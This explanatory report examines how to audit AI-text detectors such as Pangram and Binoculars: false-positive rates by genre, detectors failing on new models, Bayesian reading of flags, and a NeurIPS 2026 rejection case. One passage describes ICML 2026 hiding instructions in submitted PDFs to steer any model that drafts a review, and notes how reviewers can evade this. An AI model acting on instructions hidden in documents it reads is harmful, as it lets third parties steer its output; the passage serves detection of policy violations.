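Binoculars flagged 0.09% of the human texts overall, just under its target, but 0.3% of both the poetry and the Reddit texts. Five other sections had no flags, which lowered the average. The higher rates could be chance, since each reflects three flags where one is expected, and chance would produce three or more about 8% of the time. However, poetry also stands out in a much larger test by Masrour and colleagues. Pangram 3.3 flagged 0.49% of 12,769 human poems, more than ten times its rates for news (0.03%) and English academic texts (0.02%).

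Cui and colleagues calculate the 95% upper limit on a detector's false-positive rate in each section, and they reject the detector if any section's limit exceeds 1%. In a section of 1,000 texts, a detector passes with four false positives (a limit of 0.91%) and fails with five (1.05%). With only 521 reviews, it passes with one and fails with two. The 1% limit is ten times the target rate of 0.1%, so the check catches only large failures in individual sections. Showing that every section meets the target would take about 3,000 texts per section with no false positives.

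NormDetect combines the Binoculars score with a small classifier for each section. The classifier uses eight statistics, such as the text's length and how evenly its surprising words are spread. Cui and colleagues chose how much weight to give the classifier using only training data, and they ruled out any weight at which the detector flagged more than 0.5% of the human texts in any of five subsets. They then set one threshold for the whole site. NormDetect caught 5 percentage points more of the AI text than Binoculars did (95% interval 3.0 to 7.2), and no section failed the check.

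Fast-DetectGPT caught more AI texts than NormDetect, but it also flagged 21 human texts, nearly three times as many as its target allowed. When Cui and colleagues loosened NormDetect's threshold until it also flagged 21, it caught 61.2% of AI texts, about the same as Fast-DetectGPT. An auditor who compared the detectors by their nominal false-positive rates would have missed this.

The trained classifier DeBERTa-v3 caught far more AI texts than NormDetect, with one fewer false positive. It failed the check only because it wrongly flagged two of the 521 reviews. It would have passed with one, so the failure is weak evidence against it. A better reason for caution is that the same eleven language models wrote both its training examples and the AI texts in the test, so its 82.8% doesn't show how well it would detect text from other models.

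### New language models

Text length and genre can push the false-positive rate above its target. A new language model leaves that rate unchanged, but the detector stops catching AI text from the new model, and testing on more human control texts won't reveal this.

Nakajima and Mizuno measured this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, with 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences. Then 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, each reduced every abstract to bullet points and wrote a new abstract from them. This is much heavier use than polishing.

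They trained a neural classifier on the human abstracts and rewrites of 3,164 papers and tested it on 791 others. They set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts, using papers that no detector had trained on. In most real cases, a new model's text arrives before anybody has trained a detector on it, so they also trained detectors only on the same vendor's earlier versions:

| Training examples | Typical version | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
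|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by the same version | 99.9% caught | 100.0% caught | 97.4% caught |
| Rewrites by the vendor's earlier versions only | 95.4% caught | 26.6% caught | 3.8% caught |

The "typical version" figures are medians, and the one in the second row leaves out GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, a freely available model that Meta released in August 2026. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but far fewer for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

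Even when the threshold was loosened so that the detectors flagged 5% of human abstracts, they caught only 57.9% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. Detection also collapsed with two other rewriting prompts, and with a simpler detector that only counts words. Nakajima and Mizuno calibrated four existing free detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, to the same 1% false-positive rate, and each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites of every version.

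A detector's age was a poor guide to whether it still worked. One trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, from August 2026, while one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. Vocabulary was a better guide. The more two versions differed in how often they used each word, the less well a detector trained on one caught the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85 over 253 pairs. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from all of their own vendors' earlier versions.

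Detectors can miss text from older models too. Those trained on text from OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. An auditor looking at papers from several years therefore has to test a detector on text from the models people were using each year.

The study covers only one journal and no models from Anthropic or Google. Its design favors the detectors in one respect, because they were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, which an auditor can rarely arrange.

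### Combined and pooled detectors

An institution with examples from all 23 versions could train a separate detector for each and flag an abstract if any of them does. If each one wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts and their errors are independent, the share flagged by at least one is

1 − 0.99^23 ≈ 21%

In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the errors overlapped, presumably because some human abstracts resemble the output of several models, but the screen still flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The alternative, a single detector trained on all the examples, flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some rewrites by that model.

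Much of the difference in false positives comes from how the researchers set the thresholds. In a supplementary test, they combined the 23 detectors into a single screen. For each abstract, they converted each detector's score into a percentile among its scores for human abstracts, took the highest of the 23 percentiles as the abstract's score, and applied one threshold to that score.

| | 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 23 detectors, one shared threshold | One pooled detector |
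|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts flagged | 11.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 rewrites caught | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 rewrites caught | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | 98.6% | 83.6% | 66.2% |

The 23 detectors together caught more rewrites than the pooled one at nearly the same false-positive rate. The pooled detector was at a disadvantage because it trained on only one rewrite per paper, or about 140 examples from each version. Training it on all the rewrites didn't reliably help, as it then missed 11% to 75% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites, depending on how the researchers split the papers.

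An auditor who combines detectors, for example by flagging a manuscript when either Pangram or GPTZero does, should therefore calibrate the combination.

Calibration reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. With separate thresholds, each detector added to catch a new model also adds false flags, and the false positive rate rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with 23. A shared threshold keeps false positives near 1%, but it has to rise as detectors are added, and the share of Muse-Glimmer rewrites the screen missed rose from 1.4% to 16.4%.

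Commercial detectors lean heavily towards avoiding false flags. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Meta released Muse-Glimmer about three months after this version of Pangram, so Pangram's training data probably didn't include its output. Pangram missed about a quarter of the rewrites in the social sciences, around a third in the life and physical sciences, and nearly half in the health sciences. The health figure is the least certain because it comes from only 40 papers, each rewritten by all 23 model versions.

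Pangram has faced this trade-off in its own updates. When it announced version 3.3, the company acknowledged that text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human (Pangram, 2026). It reported a threefold improvement in detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement for Claude Opus 4.7. It promised no increase in false positives and says its overall rate fell, partly because of better results on poetry, but it also mentions "a slight uptick" for human text that had gone through Google Translate. If the company measured this on the 600 translated texts in its model card, where version 3.3 made one error, the increase could come from a single text. Still, an update can lower the overall false positive rate while raising it for people who write in one language and publish in another.

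If a flag could lead to an accusation, it makes sense to hold the false-positive rate fixed, even if the detector misses more AI-written text as a result. The audit report should list the models whose text the detector may be missing.

### When to recheck and what to record

Nakajima and Mizuno argue that the need to recheck a detector depends on which models have come out since the last test, not on how much time has passed. Vendors' updates to their detectors matter too. Pangram released version 3.3 on May 13, 2026, 3.3.1 on May 15, and 3.3.2 on May 18. Version 3.3.1 changed how the detector divides documents longer than 450 words, and 3.3.2 changed fewer than 3% of the detector's predictions. A 3% change would alter 30 verdicts in an audit of 1,000 manuscripts, far more than the number of false positives implied by the company's advertised rate.

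| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| The detector's version changes | Rescore the control texts and a set of AI texts, and recalculate both error rates |
| A widely used language model comes out | Have it write texts of the audited kind, and measure how many the detector catches |
| The audit adds a genre, a language or a much shorter kind of text | Collect new control texts and calibrate on them separately |
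| The auditor adds a detector or changes which labels count as a flag | Recalibrate the whole screen |
| Before each round of scoring | Rescore about 100 fixed texts, since changed scores can reveal an unannounced update |

After a new model comes out, an auditor can run a simple early check by comparing word frequencies in a sample of its texts with those in earlier models' texts on the same subjects. An unusually large difference is a reason to test the detector immediately.

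Old results may be impossible to reproduce. Pangram kept version 3 available only until September 30, 2026, according to The Decoder, and the reports in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) already come from version 4.1. That version's model card excludes AI translations and reference sections from its intended use and warns that extracting text from PDFs can introduce errors. File format and cleaning therefore belong in the audit's records, along with these other settings:

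- the detector's exact version and the dates of scoring, plus the scoring models and token limit for a free detector
- the labels or scores that count as a flag, including any "mixed" label, which changed the miss rates in Epoch AI's test
- the target false-positive rate, the threshold, and how many control texts scored above it
- the source, dates, genre and lengths of the control texts
- the minimum length for a verdict, and the size of the windows if the detector divides long documents
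- the language models and prompts behind the latest sensitivity test
- the raw output for every text, because the vendor may retire the version before anybody appeals

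## Judging a single document

An auditor can work out how likely it is that a flagged text is AI-written from the detector's sensitivity, its false-positive rate, and an estimate of how likely that was before the scan. The detector can't supply that estimate.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose that 10% of the manuscripts sent to a magazine are AI-written, and that the editor's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 manuscripts, 1,000 are AI-written, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 that people wrote. Of the 990 flags, 900 are right, so a flagged manuscript has a 91% chance of being AI-written.

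The same calculation is shorter in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The odds after a flag are the correct flags divided by the wrong ones:

(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.01)

The 10,000 cancels, and the rest splits into two parts:

odds after a flag = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.01) = prior odds × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

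The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Here it is 90, because the detector is 90 times as likely to flag a text written by a model as one written by a person. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 90 gives odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

The table gives the probability that a flagged text is AI-written, at a sensitivity of 90%:

| Share of such texts that are AI-written | False-positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
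|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 15% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A sensitivity of 90% is realistic for a good detector on some kinds of text. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on academic papers, in which Pangram identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text. The false-positive rate matters more than sensitivity. Cutting sensitivity from 90% to 45% halves the likelihood ratio, but raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5% divides it by 50.

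The likelihood ratio also differs between groups of writers. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of native speakers' texts and 1% of non-native speakers', and a tenth of each group's texts are AI-written. A flagged text then has a 99% probability of being AI-written if the writer is a native speaker, and 91% if not. Plagramme flagged 23% of the old TOEFL essays. At a sensitivity of 90%, its likelihood ratio there would be about 4, and a flag would raise the probability of AI use from 10% to only 30%. It flagged none of the American pupils' essays, and the same calculation for them gives at least 75%.

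The absence of a flag also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of AI texts the detector passes divided by the share of human texts it passes. In the health sciences, Pangram passed 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts and nearly all the human ones, so if you thought there was a 10% chance that an abstract was AI-rewritten, the absence of a flag would lower that only to about 5%.

The prior should come from what is known about similar documents, and the auditor should not count the same evidence twice. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist quoted by NPR, says detectors weigh patterns in word choice, punctuation and sentence structure, such as frequent em dashes and ideas grouped in threes. If an editor suspects a manuscript because of its em dashes and a detector then flags it, the flag probably reflects some of the same features. Raising the prior because of the dashes and then multiplying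 by the full likelihood ratio would overstate the evidence for AI use.

If two detectors with likelihood ratios of 90 both flag a document, their combined ratio is 8,100 if their errors are independent, but the second adds almost nothing if they wrongly flag the same people. NPR reported that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, that several detection tools had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote herself. NPR doesn't name the tools, and without their error rates on that kind of prose, nobody can say how strong the evidence was.

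### Why "99% AI" isn't this probability

Some detectors return a percentage that can be mistaken for the result of the calculation above. Pangram's percentage is supposed to be the share of the text that is AI-written, and a separate label gives the confidence. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complains that many people read "100% AI" as "100% sure".

A detector's percentage can be wrong even when read as the share of a text that AI wrote. deBoer took 239 words he had published in 2017 and added 71 words from ChatGPT. Pangram labelled the whole passage 100% AI with high confidence, though the correct share was 23%. A founder of Pangram replied that version 3.3 judged segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, so a mostly human segment with strong signs of AI counted as AI. The founder promised improvements in the next version. But *Claiming to Detect AI-Written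 Texts*, whose trials include version 4.1, still found that unchanged sentences switched categories when other parts of the text changed.

Other detectors return something like a probability, but it has a prior built in. If a classifier's scores are accurate on a test set that is half AI-written, 99% of the texts it scores at 0.99 are AI-written. The prior odds in that set are 1 to 1, so the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If only 10% of the magazine's manuscripts are AI-written, a manuscript with the same score has a 92% chance of being AI-written. If only 1% are, the chance is 50%.

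NPR reports that in late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector gave 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Hardly any books published in 2019 contained undisclosed prose by a language model, so the probability that a machine wrote the passage was close to zero before the test and stayed there whatever the detector returned. Callison-Burch suggests that the book may have been in the models' training data. Some detectors flag the US Constitution for the same reason. This explanation can't apply to McGraw's sample, which was unpublished.

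### Scanning one writer twenty times

As with the admissions essays, a low false-positive rate per text adds up to a higher one per writer. At a rate of 1%, the chance that a detector wrongly flags at least one of twenty human texts is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

if the errors are independent. At 0.1% it is 2%, and at 0.01% it is 0.2%. The same applies to passages within one document. An essay of 5,000 words contains about 17 passages of 300 words, so an accuser who scans each one separately, at a rate of 1% per passage, has a 16% chance of finding something to post even if a person wrote the whole essay.

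deBoer's case shows how this happens. An accuser posted that Pangram had labelled one section of an old essay, about 300 words long, as 100% AI. deBoer, who says he never uses AI to write, repeated the scan and got the same result. He then scanned the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram labelled it 100% human. When he cut the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human as well. The founder agreed that a verdict on 5,000 words carries far more weight than one on a paragraph.

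The errors may not be independent, though. If a person's style triggers the detector, it will do so again. In the extreme case, a 1% false-positive rate could mean that the detector flags everything by one honest writer in a hundred and nothing by the others. The chance of at least one false flag in twenty texts would then be 1%, compared with 18% if errors were independent, but a writer who was flagged would be flagged all twenty times. Three false flags in a row would happen to one honest writer in a million if errors were independent, but to one in a hundred in the extreme case, where the second and third flags add no evidence.

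Most detectors probably fall between spreading their errors evenly across writers and concentrating them on a few. The errors on the admissions essays were only slightly concentrated on particular applicants. A writer whose texts are falsely flagged 20% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one false flag in twenty texts, even if the detector's average false-positive rate is very low.

An auditor can look for this by scanning the writer's work from before ChatGPT. McGraw has written professionally for more than twenty years, so there should be plenty of material. Suppose a detector flags three of twenty old texts. That suggests a personal false-positive rate of about 15% and a likelihood ratio of 6, so a new flag would raise a 10% suspicion of AI use only to 40%. If it flags none of the twenty, the writer's rate could still be as high as 14%, so a clean result doesn't prove that the writer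 isn't prone to false positives. As with other control texts, unpublished work is safer to use.

### Public accusations

Any Substack user can now scan writing on the platform with Pangram, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*. People who scan many posts usually publicise only the flagged ones, so others can't tell how many they scanned.

Scanning many different writers doesn't by itself make each flag less reliable. Suppose readers scan 100,000 posts, a tenth of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate Pangram advertises. They get 9,000 correct flags and nine wrong ones, so 99.9% of the accusations are true. But nine honest people are also accused, and their accusers can correctly say that the detector is almost never wrong. *America Has a Pangram Problem*, an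 article in The Atlantic, argues that a mostly reliable detector may be more dangerous than a broken one, and the difficulty of rebutting a false accusation is one reason it could be.

A flag is weaker evidence when someone has searched through many texts by one person to find it. deBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT came out. He calculates that Pangram would wrongly flag two or three of them at the 0.19% false-positive rate it reported in 2024. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.12, and the chance of at least one false flag is 11%. He also counts about 18,000 paragraphs, which would produce nearly two false flags at the same rate. Detectors make more errors on short texts, so the real number could be higher.

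If deBoer had used a model for a tenth of the 1,200 posts, a detector with 90% sensitivity would flag about 108. A single flag would therefore be strong evidence against routine AI use, although it would look damning if an accuser posted it without mentioning the other posts.

beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports that the news site Semafor ran Pangram on 310 guest columns from three American newspapers, and that Pangram labelled ten of them at least 80% AI. At Pangram's advertised false positive rate, the expected number of false flags would be 0.03, and even at a rate of 1% it would be three. Most of the ten labels are therefore probably correct, but these figures don't identify which, if any, are mistakes.

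In October 2026, an article in The Atlantic accused the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African writing, of generating the winning story with a model, and the winner published a response. Prompted by the dispute, *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses what a system's claimed "accuracy", which is an average over a test set, means for one particular input.

Writers who fear being flagged also change how they write. McGraw told NPR that she now avoids em dashes, which she had used for decades, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the detector is making authors change their writing.

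### Evidence that doesn't depend on style

An auditor who wants more certainty needs evidence whose errors are independent of the detector's. The auditor can then multiply the odds by that evidence's likelihood ratio as well.

#### Drafts and version histories

A word processor's version history is evidence independent of the detector, because it records typing rather than style. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* uses two hypothetical researchers to show why such records are needed. One has a model build an argument and accepts it unread, while the other works the argument out in a long dialogue with the model and checks every step. Both then ask the model to write up the argument and get identical wording. Their drafts and chat logs could distinguish the two cases, which no detector could do from the text alone.

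The article also warns that these records are always partial. A person can retype a model's text by hand, which leaves a history that looks human. Some honest writers have no useful history, for example because they draft on paper, dictate, work offline, or write in their first language and paste in a translation. So a detailed history is good evidence for the writer, but not having one is weak evidence against them. Requiring everyone to keep a history would amount to surveillance, which the article opposes, suggesting selective documentation instead.

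#### Marked manuscripts

In 2026, the conference ICML checked whether its reviewers had used language models, without using AI-text detectors. One of its two review policies banned the models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to review under the strict one. The organisers put hidden instructions in the submitted PDFs that would subtly influence a review if a model wrote it from the file (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They then looked for that influence in the reviews, and a person checked every match.

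ICML found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which 506 reviewers had used a model after agreeing not to. Conferences often require authors to review other papers in return for having their own considered. ICML rejected 497 papers because the 398 people reviewing on their behalf had broken the rule, so some co-authors were penalized for a review someone else had written.

ICML's organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews, and if people had written all of them, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be expected to flag about eight. The difference arises because ICML chose the mark at random and could calculate how often a person would produce it by accident, whereas nobody can calculate how often a person will happen to write like a model.

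The method can still miss reviewers who used a model. In tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer who knows about the instructions can easily get around them. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gives a model the PDF and copies out the answer.

This method seems fairer to non-native writers than a detector, because reviewers who ask a model to polish their own draft without giving it the paper never trigger the hidden instruction. It could wrongly flag blind reviewers if their screen readers read the hidden text aloud and they mention it, though the human check should catch this. It works only for texts written in response to a file the auditor controls, so it can't help an editor judge an unsolicited short story.

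#### Fabricated references and leftover text

Language models sometimes invent references, and anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. When ICLR announced that it would reject 2026 submissions with heavy undisclosed use of language models, it named invented references among the results of extensive or careless use. The preprint server arXiv now bans all of a paper's authors for a year if the paper contains conclusive evidence that they didn't check a model's output, such as an invented reference or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports this penalty and a Columbia University study of biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026.

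If people working without models still invented references at the 2023 rate, they would account for at most 4 of every 57 papers that contain invented references today. The other 93% or so would be due to whatever has changed since, most likely AI use. An invented reference is therefore strong evidence that a model was involved somewhere, regardless of how the prose reads. It doesn't show that a model wrote the prose, because an author may have asked only for help with the bibliography. A checker can also mistake an obscure source for an invented one. This is most likely to happen to authors who cite older books, local journals or works in languages with several transliterations, so the auditor should ask for a copy of the source before concluding anything.

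*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten preprints with unfinished or placeholder text. One states that all its values are "simulated placeholder results". Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found the examples by automated search and checked them by hand. He cautions that they don't establish whether AI was involved. An editor may not need to know, since a paper that reports invented measurements is unacceptable either way.

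#### Interviews with authors

Shah also edits the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), where he tried talking to authors. TMLR published his account on September 16, 2026. During two weeks in August, he picked ten submissions heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to a conversation. According to 机器之心, one author withdrew, one was too busy and one didn't turn up, so he discussed seven papers with their authors. He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about the methods.

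| Result of the interview | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the main ideas but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Couldn't answer basic questions | 3 |

The three authors in the last row had each submitted alone, so none could say that a colleague had done that part. Two authors who had failed basic questions later sent written answers, and Pangram labelled both replies 100% AI. Here the flag agreed with evidence unrelated to wording.

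An interview tests whether authors understand their paper, not whether they wrote it. Someone can understand an AI-written paper well, and an honest author can be nervous or have forgotten a detail. The only author who answered every question had made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions, so the journal rejected that paper too but allowed the author to resubmit. The sample was small, informally chosen and taken entirely from papers that already looked weak, so the results don't show how common it is for authors to be unable to answer questions about their papers. Interviews also take time. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers.

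*Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (TMLR, 2026) announces that from January 2027 the journal will ask some authors to pass an automated interview before review. The system, greCAPTCHA, by Shah and three colleagues, writes questions from the paper and from the author's statement of what they contributed, and the author answers under supervision. In a test, 31 researchers answered questions about their own paper and about an unfamiliar one. The system scored answers about the researcher's own paper higher in about 90% of comparisons between the two kinds of answer. Multiple-choice questions hardly helped tell the two apart, because people could look up the answers in the PDF.

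The lowest error rate in the test was about 20%, so the system might fail one genuine author in five. Suppose it also catches 80% of authors who don't understand their paper. The likelihood ratio of a failed interview is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a failure raises a prior suspicion of 10% to only 31%. On those figures, a failed automated interview is much weaker evidence than a flag from a good detector.

An interview could still be useful in combination with a flag. If a flag has brought the odds of AI use to 10 to 1, a failed interview would raise them to 40 to 1, or 98%, and a passed one would lower them to 2.5 to 1, or 71%. This calculation assumes that the detector's errors and the interview's errors are independent, and for some people they may not be. Participants worried that the interview also measures English and typing speed, which would disadvantage non-native speakers and disabled researchers.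 If the detector wrongly flagged more non-native writers and the interview wrongly failed more of them, the two results would seem to confirm each other. Letting authors answer in their preferred language, or speak instead of typing, could reduce the problem. Other participants pointed out that they couldn't answer for sections a co-author had written, and one was annoyed when the marking scheme rejected their explanation of something they had designed.

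### Whether to act on the flag alone

Some people think current error rates are low enough to act on. Jack Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, argues that presenting AI writing as one's own is fraud and that Pangram can detect it. He disputes the claim that detectors are biased against African writers, citing a test by the blogger Cremieux in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles published in the Pan African Review before 2024. The share flagged rose in 2024 and much further in 2025 and 2026. If Pangram were reacting to a regional style of English, it should have flagged the older articles too.

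This is the right kind of test, but 150 articles are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 2%. At that rate, with 90% sensitivity and a 10% prior, a flagged article would have an 83% chance of being AI-written. Larger samples support Whitcomb better. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts, so its false-positive rate there is probably below 0.1%. Even if it caught only half of the AI-written abstracts, a flag would raise the probability of AI use from 10% to about 98%. Few other kinds of evidence available to an editor are that strong. In 2026, the NeurIPS conference rejected submissions because of detector scores.

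In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Tim Requarth says he was wrong to think that detection was good only for estimates about large populations. He still thinks that companies discount the ways detectors fail in real use, and he objects to Pangram's chief executive encouraging public call-outs.

The opposing view is that a flag should only open an inquiry. Turnitin itself warns against using its report as the sole basis for an adverse decision about a student. deBoer would go further and investigate a writer's whole body of work before accusing anyone. The Authors Guild, as NPR reports, compares the current atmosphere to witch hunts, since an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive. The strongest argument for this view holds even if detectors are good. A published error rate is an average over the writers in a test set, and the accused may be someone whose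 own rate nobody has measured, such as a poet or a chemist writing in a third language.

The two sides also have different actions in mind. A simple rule is to take an action if the odds of AI use after a flag exceed the number of times worse it is to punish an innocent writer that way than to miss an AI text. With a 10% prior and 90% sensitivity, those odds are 100 to 1 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10 to 1 at 1%, and 2 to 1 at 5%. Someone who considers a wrongful expulsion or public accusation a thousand times worse than a miss shouldn't do either based on any of these flags. Wrongly declining a story may be only a few times worse than a miss, so a flag at a 1% false-positive rate would justify declining it.

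Neil Clarke, the editor of the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, also distinguishes between screening submissions and accusing writers. He doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, but he told NPR that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. His magazine received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when he had to stop accepting them for a time.

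A writer who is quietly rejected over a detector flag never finds out why and can't object. McGraw learned about the flags only because the client told her, and the client says the flags didn't decide the matter. If many magazines use the same detector, they could all turn down a writer whose style triggers it, without the writer knowing why. An editor who rejects on a flag should at least tell the writer that a detector played a part and offer to look at drafts or older work. Any action that names the writer publicly, or takes away a degree, a job or a prize, should also rest on evidence that doesn't come from the wording.

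## A worked case from NeurIPS 2026

In early June 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 papers from its Position Paper Track without review, mostly because a detector had flagged nearly all of their text. The track publishes arguments about what the field should do, and the rejected papers made up 18.4% of its submissions. The chairs said they would also reject another 123 papers (12.7%) unless the authors proved that they had followed the track's rule on AI. In its announcement, NeurIPS (2026) explains the chairs' method and gives most of the numbers behind it, so outsiders can check each step.

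### The rule

In the track's call for papers, NeurIPS had allowed authors to use AI in their research but required them to write the paper substantially themselves, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". When they submitted, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS warned that it might reject the papers of anyone who broke it.

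This rule is about wording, so authors broke it if a model wrote the text, even if the ideas were their own. A detector is better suited to checking wording than the origin of ideas. But the call did not mention a detector or a threshold, or tell authors to keep their drafts. Papers were due on May 6. The chairs used Pangram 3.3.2, which was released on May 18, a few days after an update that improved its detection of the newest models. An author who checked a paper with Pangram before submitting it could have got a lower score than the chairs did.

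### The score

Pangram splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words by default and gives each one a probability of containing AI-generated text. The chairs counted a window as AI above 0.75, the point at which Pangram's own label changes from moderate assistance to AI. A paper's score is then

score = words in windows above 0.75 / all words

or, since the windows are of similar length, roughly the share of windows flagged. Because each window counts as all or nothing, a paper can score 100% while containing a good deal of human writing, as the chairs point out.

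On this default setting, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. (Some of the chairs' tables count 971 submissions, a difference too small to matter.) Because submissions are confidential, Pangram agreed with the chairs not to keep any of the data. The chairs don't say how they extracted the text from the PDFs or whether they scored references and appendices, which an outsider would need to know to reproduce the scores.

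### The control papers

The chairs found 28.2% surprisingly high and compared it with results from other collections of papers. Their negative control was 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT came out. Many FAccT papers resemble position papers in style and subject. The chairs also scored samples from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations.

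| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Pangram flagged none of 159 papers, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.9%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 18 of the 969 submissions. Even if all 18 were among the 301 papers the chairs acted against, 94% of the 301 would still contain a lot of AI text. At Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of wrongly flagged papers is about 0.1.

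These figures are reliable only if the submissions resemble the FAccT papers, and the two groups differ in some ways. The FAccT papers had passed peer review and been revised for publication, while the submissions include students' first attempts and papers that only the author had read. FAccT papers are also public, so Pangram could have trained on them. The chairs report no breakdown by authors' first language for either group, so the control can't show whether the false-positive rate is higher for non-native writers. Rejected pre-ChatGPT submissions to other machine-learning conferences would have been a useful second control, even though most are technical papers.

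The control rules out the idea that Pangram flags writing simply because it argues about AI. So do the FAccT 2025 results, where only two of 204 papers scored 50% or more.

The chairs also cite a finding that only 1% of papers accepted at ICLR 2026 were AI-generated. Accepted papers are a poor comparison for submissions, because reviewers have already rejected the weakest ones. Pangram's own analysis found that 9% of ICLR's submissions had more than half AI text, after ICLR had removed some fully AI-generated papers. That is still far below the 70.5% for the position papers. The 2025 position-paper figure may also leave out rejected papers, because NeurIPS (2025) reported 657 submissions to that year's track and the chairs scored 536. If the missing papers were mostly early rejections, the true 2025 share could be higher and the rise since then smaller.

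### Smaller windows

A few AI-written sentences can get a 300-word window flagged, so the chairs tried windows of about 100 and about 50 words. To see how much AI text the shorter windows would miss, they had ChatGPT write ten position papers and scored those too.

| Window size | Ten ChatGPT papers: average score | Ten ChatGPT papers: scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 50% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% |
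|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.16% |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 | not given | not given | not given |

They chose 100-word windows, and the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that fall is lost sensitivity, since only seven of the ten ChatGPT papers still scored at least 90%, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. If ChatGPT had written every word of the roughly 415 papers that scored at least 90% on the default windows, about 290 should have stayed there, but only about 123 did. Seven out of ten is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%. Even 35% would have left about 145. Many of the papers that dropped below 90% were probably mixtures of human and AI text, which the smaller windows separated better, or used models that Pangram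 detects less reliably.

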